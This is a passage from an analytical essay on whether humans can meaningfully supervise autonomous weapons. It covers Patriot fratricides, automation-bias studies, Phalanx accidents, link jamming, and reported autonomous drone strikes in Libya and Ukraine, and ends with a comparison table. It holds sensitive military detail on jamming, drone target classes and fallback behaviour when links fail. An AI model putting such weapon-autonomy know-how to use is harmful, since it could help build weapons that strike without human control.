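Their trust was easy to understand. In those 11 engagements, a crew that always believed the system would have been right nine times. The costs of the two possible mistakes were also very unequal. The slides on MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that failing to launch could cost thousands of lives, and shooting down a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. Take 1,000 and 10 as rough figures, and let *p* be the chance that a track is a real missile. Firing then minimises the expected number of deaths whenever

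1,000*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

which is true if *p* is above about 1%. A crew could think that a track was almost certainly friendly and still have good reason to fire. The figures don't fit every case, since the Tornado crew believed the missile was heading for their own radar, but they show why telling operators to be more sceptical may change very little. A working radio, or a correct identification code, would have helped them more.

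Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He doubts that anyone knows what adequate training would be, because people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in. The Army improved its training after 2003, but similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley warned the Army about these dangers in 1992, so he has a reason to see the 2003 incidents as confirmation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached much the same view about trust.

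Ding is less hopeful about training. He thinks even experienced operators would have had very little time and information to override the Patriot's classifications. He blames the development process, in which developers asked for soldiers' views only once the design was almost fixed and nobody checked whether operators could supervise the weapon as intended.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

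Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance automation bias. It can lead to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows the machine's bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a way to measure errors of commission by counting how often people abandon a correct judgment after the machine gives them a wrong one.

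More accurate machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a weapon improves from ten wrong proposals in every 100 to two, but its operator, now used to good proposals, catches 20% of the wrong ones instead of 80%. Wrong attacks would fall only from 2 to 1.6 per 100 proposals. The weapon's makers could truthfully report that it makes one-fifth as many errors, even though almost as many civilians would die.

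Monitoring also makes operators less aware of the situation. A general described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley describes operators who have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. When something goes wrong, they are slower to notice and need time to work out what is happening before they can act. With less hands-on practice, they may also lose the skills they would need to take over.

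However, recent experiments suggest that soldiers don't always defer to machines. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take part in an experiment, and 236 completed it. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers could therefore measure both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they would do better to follow. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task.

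The cadets had received military training and some teaching about AI, which may explain the difference. The researchers say they can't prove this, and the cadets also differed from the public sample in other ways, such as having chosen a military career. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias could work.

A larger study found too little trust in AI. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers tested how a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

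These results are good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. A person who hesitates when many civilians could die is doing part of a supervisor's job. But both studies concern someone considering a recommendation, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. Neither result is much evidence of how an operator would act with six seconds to veto a launch after watching an empty screen for hours. The effect of time pressure is also uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that some studies found people rely on automation more when hurried, while others found they rely on it less.

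Distrusting an automated system can also get people killed. Kahn and colleagues say the Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification of the airliner, which would make the disaster a case of algorithm aversion. But given Ding's account of the display, it seems at least as likely that the crew misread the data.

### How the operator's job shrank

The Patriot's history might be unusual, so other air defence systems are worth examining too. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems and examines how people and machines worked together in four that had brought down civilian or friendly military aircraft. Besides the Patriot and Vincennes incidents, its cases include the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

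They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision. They called the remaining jobs "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may do almost nothing for hours and then have seconds to judge whether a system is mistaken, even though it processes far more data than she can.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack, in addition to the ability to abort it. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's conclusions rather than simply trust them. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have chosen not to fire, but they seem to have met none of these three conditions. Their training had not prepared them for the system's mistakes, they were cut off from the wider picture of the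 airspace, and they had a minute to question a system they had learned to trust.

The study also challenges the assumption that strict limits on how air defence systems operate amount to meaningful human control. Because of this assumption, these systems have attracted little criticism, though at least 89 armed forces use them. Bode and Watts think that using them has quietly lowered the standard for human control, so that a very small human role now seems normal.

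They have strong evidence of how the operator's role has changed and weaker evidence on whether the change made attacks less accurate. They chose the four systems for close study because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often such systems fail, or whether operators with more to do would have failed less. The US pilots who shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994 had a much larger role and still attacked the wrong targets. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm people trying to handle each one.

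### When the link is gone

Everything so far depends on the operator being able to reach the weapon. A Patriot crew sits close to its launchers, and Defense One points out that the crews in 2003 could physically disable the system to prevent more shootdowns. The officer can reach the drone only by radio. A software "kill switch" works only if the radio link is up and the drone's software still responds to commands.

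An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise that drowns out the signal. The jammer is often closer to the drone than the officer is, which gives it an advantage because a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it travels. If the officer is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre from it, the noise reaching the drone is (10/1)² = 100 times as strong as her signal. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes can help, but the drone's task takes it away from the officer and towards the enemy.

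A good communication link is almost impossible in some places. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so underwater vehicles often communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second in water. A report from a vehicle 30 kilometres away takes 20 seconds to reach the operator, and her order takes another 20 to get back, so it arrives at least 40 seconds after the events she was judging. Forces may also cut the link deliberately, because an enemy can use a drone's transmissions to find the drone or its operators.

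Designers therefore have to choose what a drone does when the link fails. It could disarm and land, so that it never attacks unsupervised, but then an enemy with a jammer can stop every drone in the area. It could continue only against a vehicle the officer has already approved, in which case she still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack. Or it could go on searching by itself. Armies will be under pressure to accept more autonomy where jamming is heaviest, and Ukrainian companies have already developed drones that can finish an attack after losing contact, according to Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war*. Jamming may therefore leave a drone with an abort button unsupervised in the battles an army bought it for, even if it was supervised throughout its trials.

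### Limits in place of a supervisor

Defenders of design limits can use this evidence to support their case. If people watch badly and communication links fail, limits matter most where nobody can intervene, because a limit such as a 20-minute timer still works without a radio link.

The Tornado gives this reply some support. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, might have spared the aircraft without the crew having to act in their one minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quotes a similar argument made at the time by Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, that if crews couldn't tell a missile from an aircraft, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Better limits are surely more useful than an improved abort button when nobody can contact the weapon.

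But this reply treats limits as a substitute for supervision. Suppose a jammer cuts the officer's link to the drone in the tenth minute. The square, the timer and the target profile don't change, so if they were a form of supervision, that supervision would continue. Yet the officer can no longer see the drone or stop it. Her limits matter more now because she can't supervise it.

The evidence also poses a problem for critics, because a treaty that required only the technical ability to intervene would let one officer oversee 20 drones and leave half their attacks unreviewed.

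Some design limits can make supervision more effective. Suppose the drone dives from 150 metres at 30 metres a second, giving the officer five seconds to react. If engineers make it circle for 30 seconds after it finds a match, she has 35 seconds and a wider view in which she might notice the stretchers. They could also make it disarm if the link drops, or cap the number of drones that one person oversees. All of these limits have military drawbacks. For example, a carrier may drive under the trees while the drone circles.

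A ship with six seconds to respond has no time for such a delay. Its crew can still supervise the air defence system as a whole by watching the surrounding airspace, switching to automatic mode when they expect an attack, and switching back if an airliner comes near. This requires reliable information about who is flying nearby, which the Patriot crew in Kuwait did not have.

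## What has happened when autonomous weapons were used

A naval crew relies on both design limits and supervision when it watches the airspace and switches its guns to automatic only if it expects an attack. Other forces have launched weapons that nobody could watch or recall. To judge how the limits performed, it helps to know who set them, who could observe the weapon, who could stop it, whether the result stayed within the limits, and how good the evidence is. In some of the best-known cases, the evidence is too poor to answer most of these questions.

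### Guns that defend ships

The Phalanx, an American gun with its own radar, has protected warships from missiles since about 1980. In automatic mode, its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum, and whether its path could bring it to the ship. If all three are true, the gun opens fire, though none of these checks shows whether the object is friendly. The radar then tracks both the bullets and the object to correct the aim.

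The gun is effective only out to about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers that distance in less than two seconds, so nobody can usefully veto a particular burst. The crew instead decides when to put the gun in automatic mode.

In January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile that came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. The gun's settings in effect limit it to fast objects heading straight for the ship, and the missile closely matched that description.

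The Phalanx has also hit friendly ships. During an exercise in 1989, the gun on USS El Paso destroyed a target drone and then fired again as the wreckage fell. Some of the bullets struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri responded to an Iraqi missile attack by releasing chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

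Both guns probably operated within their settings, which specified what to shoot at but not what lay behind it. The crews were present, but a burst is so short that they could at best prevent the next one. People can also make this kind of mistake. In 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used its Phalanx in an exercise and shot down the American aircraft towing the target. Both airmen survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the firing order too early.

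These accidents are well documented because crews saw them happen and investigators could inspect the damage. There have been few of them given that many navies have carried the gun for decades, though crews keep it in automatic mode for only a small part of that time.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish company STM, that dives into its target and explodes. According to KPBS (2021), it can work autonomously or under manual control. It became famous because of a few sentences in a UN report about the civil war in Libya.

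In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government attacked troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that either drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

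The passage doesn't establish that a machine killed people on its own initiative, although the incident is often cited as the first such case. It describes how the weapons had been programmed, not what any one of them did. The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the convoys, and the panel's phrase "remotely engaged" could mean that operators were flying them. According to the ICRC, a second passage reports that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but they were under attack from several kinds of weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

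Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM denied the Kargu-2 could carry out autonomous strikes. STM was not a neutral source, since it was facing a scandal, but no public log or recovered software contradicts its denial. Nobody can judge whether any limits on the drones worked without knowing whether a person was flying them.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

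In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a Ukrainian test on the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. By his account, as reported in SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software looked for targets in a designated area and attacked them. The drones had no link to an operator, so no operator could see the video or intervene.

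People had therefore set one clear limit, the area, and the target profile was extremely broad. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, describes the task as destroying anything that came into view of the recognition software, and Kokhanovskyy said that everything found in the area would be dead. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, such a profile may be adequate for targeting enemy trucks, but it is a poor way to identify lawful human targets because it also covers soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

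Piloted drones later inspected the area. Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No footage shows the attacks, so people inferred the cause of death from what they found. That inference is plausible, but soldiers on that front were also dying from shells, mines and piloted drones. It is also unclear what happened to the rest of the ten quadcopters. Several may have hit the same target, missed, or found nothing.

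The date is uncertain too. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024, while other accounts place it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar.

The only source for the claim is a man who sells drones and says he would love to operate without the current restrictions. Ukraine's government hasn't confirmed it. But he was describing something his own side officially forbids, which makes his account somewhat more credible than a boast about a product. If he is right, the deaths were within the limits, but the limits were so loose that they would have permitted almost any result. Nobody can now find out whether the soldiers were fighting when the drones found them.

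### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

Kokhanovskyy said that the test has not been repeated because Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. According to Glavcom, a person has to take part in identifying and confirming the target, although AI may do much of the work before that. The same report quotes a drone regiment officer as saying that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop.

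Ukraine's rule does not require anyone to watch the drone until impact. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the usual arrangement, in which an operator finds and marks a target and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming has cut the link. The rule therefore ensures that a person decides on each target, but it does not guarantee that anyone supervises each attack.

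It also reduces what the software has to do well. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial of guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. That is a low bar, since a drone that hit only half the time would pass half the time. The trial measured whether the drone could follow a vehicle, not whether it could tell whose vehicle it was, which a person has already determined under the rule.

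The ban's scope is less clear. Glavcom presents it as general, whereas dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* describes a ban on using AI for the final attack on enemy personnel. The narrower version fits better with what Ukraine has done since. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

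The rule may not last. Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax it. The British researcher Anthony King thinks human control is still both more effective and more ethical in this war, which would give Ukraine a military reason to keep the rule. Kokhanovskyy evidently disagrees, and one test with no footage isn't enough evidence to show which of them is right.

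### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. According to Outlook India, two people were first reported dead and nine injured.

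The drones were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia builds in large numbers. The New York Times published an investigation of the strike in August. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, told the newspaper that the strike was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

The drone's operators and developers had both set limits on it. The operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station, using stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course. The developers had trained its software to recognise certain classes of object. As the drone approached, the software selected the exact point to strike, most likely the station's propane tanks, and nobody could see what it had selected or stop the strike.

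Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out why Ukrainian investigators reached these conclusions:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- None of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain pictures and the code that listed what the drone should recognise and attack.

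The code is the most important of these findings because it contains a list of target classes. The missing antenna shows that nobody could have intervened, but a drone without one might be flying to fixed coordinates. The list, together with a camera and a computer to process its pictures, is good evidence that the drone was meant to find targets on its own.

The list shows what the drone could attack, but not which object it was aiming at when it hit the wall. All the investigators were Ukrainian or worked with Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. This evidence is still much better than the evidence for Libya or Bakhmut, and it is available only because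 somebody left the drone's memory unencrypted.

The limits did not prevent the deaths. The drone went where its operators had sent it and was apparently searching for the kind of object it was built to find, but a list of targets contains no instructions for avoiding an apartment building. As when Phalanx rounds hit the Missouri, the settings defined the target but did not account for what else the weapon might hit.

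Autonomy may not have caused the deaths. The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre round the building, but a human pilot might have failed too, especially if the buildings or a jammer had interrupted the video. A drone on a fixed course could have hit the same wall if it was a few metres off. A pilot with clear video would have had a chance to steer away, but jamming stops many radio-controlled drones before they reach a target, so a piloted drone might never have reached the building. The drone's ability to fly without a radio link may have mattered more than its targeting of propane tanks.

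Engineers could have reduced the danger with better limits, such as giving the drone a map of tall buildings or keeping its warhead disarmed until it was in a clear final dive. The simplest safeguard would have been to choose a target that wasn't next to homes. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and no account of the strike gives a military reason for attacking this one. If the drone had reached the propane tanks, the explosion might have killed more people.

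That makes it hard to say how far the result was from what the operators wanted. They presumably did not intend to hit the apartment building, but they sent a group of armed drones to a petrol station in a city. Supervision might not have helped much either, because anyone supervising for them would probably have shared their aims. The strike is therefore good evidence that limits protect civilians only if the people who set them want to. It doesn't show much about how a careful army's limits would perform.

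According to Tom's Hardware, the city's defenders have since put up about 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. This may save some tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise a tank may keep searching and could then find something else on its target list.

### Other uses in 2026

Russia had tested and reportedly used autonomous drones before the strike. Tom's Hardware dates AI-guided test flights of the Molniya to May 2026, after months of trials in which another Russian drone, the V2U, selected its own targets. On 3 July, three days before the strike, DSnews, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Its source was Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio expert who now advises the president on defence technology.

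According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, Fedorov announced in June that interceptor drones had autonomously shot down Russian Shahed attack drones near Kharkiv. This use is closer to the Phalanx than to the Bakhmut test, because a Shahed has a distinctive shape and no crew, and very few civilian aircraft fly over Kharkiv during the war. The main danger to civilians is probably falling wreckage, which is also a danger when a person pilots the interceptor. However, Fedorov was promoting a system he wanted to expand, and he gave no public count of mistaken attacks.

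Ukraine has also used autonomy as a fallback. In June 2025, it attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks, and it later said it had hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. The route and the surroundings did much to limit what the drones were likely to hit. On a military airfield full of parked bombers, even a drone that picks the wrong aircraft will probably hit a military one.

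By October, Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day near Zaporizhzhia, according to Beskrestnov. In UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, he also describes a drone that took off from Crimea, found a specific target in a Ukrainian port and struck it. If he is right, the drone's built-in limits worked as its operators wanted, but he doesn't explain there how anyone established that the drone had found the target by itself.

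Russia then began using similar technology against Kyiv. In December, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, said a Russian brigade was sending AI-equipped Molniyas to Zaporizhzhia and larger Geran drones, Russia's versions of the Shahed, to Kyiv. According to OBOZ.UA, Lee said some of these drones are fully autonomous, while others combine remote and automatic control. He also said their target recognition produces many false positives and nobody should use it without a human involved. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that Russia wants to put AI into more of its drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

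The limits on the drones over Kyiv are still unclear. Beskrestnov says that drones knocked off target now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Michael Naki, a Russian opposition journalist, told the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal that a drone that loses its link and its bearings will search for any target until it runs out of fuel. The military analyst Oleg Katkov described more deliberate targeting to the same channel. He says that the Geran-5 flies to a set area and looks for stored types of target in order of priority, and that Russia is training its software to attack cars and public transport (24 Канал, *Ориентируются без GPS и атакуют гражданские объекты*).

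If Naki is right, when the city's defences jam a drone, they replace whatever limits its operators chose with much looser ones. Supporters of design limits could fairly call that a bad fallback and recommend one that disarms the drone. But if Katkov is right, the operators intend to attack civilians, and the limits may be working as intended. Better software would not help then, because a more accurate drone would hit more buses.

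Neither Naki nor Katkov backs his account with recovered code like the code from Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's interior ministry counted 24 dead and 90 injured after the Russian attack of 2 December, but that toll can't be used to tell which account is right, because it doesn't show how many of the victims, if any, were hit by drones that chose their own targets. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one whose operator picked it, and differ only in its software and in how the decision was made.

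| Use | Limits and who set them | Who could observe | Who could stop it | Was the result within the limits? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on USS Jarrett, 1991 | Engineers and crew: speed, path and range | The crew | The crew, but probably not before the first burst ended | Probably, although rounds hit a friendly ship | Good: witnesses and visible damage |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Poor: a few ambiguous sentences and a denial by the maker |
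| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, about 2024 | The Ukrainian side: an area, and anything the software recognised in it | Nobody until piloted drones inspected the area | Nobody | Probably, but the limits allowed almost anything | Poor: one drone maker's account and no footage |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Operators: the petrol station. Developers: the classes of object | Nobody | Nobody | No: the drone hit a building before it reached its target | Fairly good on the missing link and the target classes, weaker on the last seconds |
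| Interceptors near Kharkiv, June 2026 | Ukrainian side: Shahed drones. Other limits are not public | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently | Limited: a minister's announcement |
| Drone from Crimea, Ukrainian port, by October 2026 | Russian operators: a specific target | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently | Limited: one Ukrainian adviser's account |
| Geran drones over Kyiv, late 2026 | Disputed | Nobody for the fully autonomous ones, operators for some others | The same | Impossible to tell while the limits are unknown | Mixed: several experts, with conflicting explanations |
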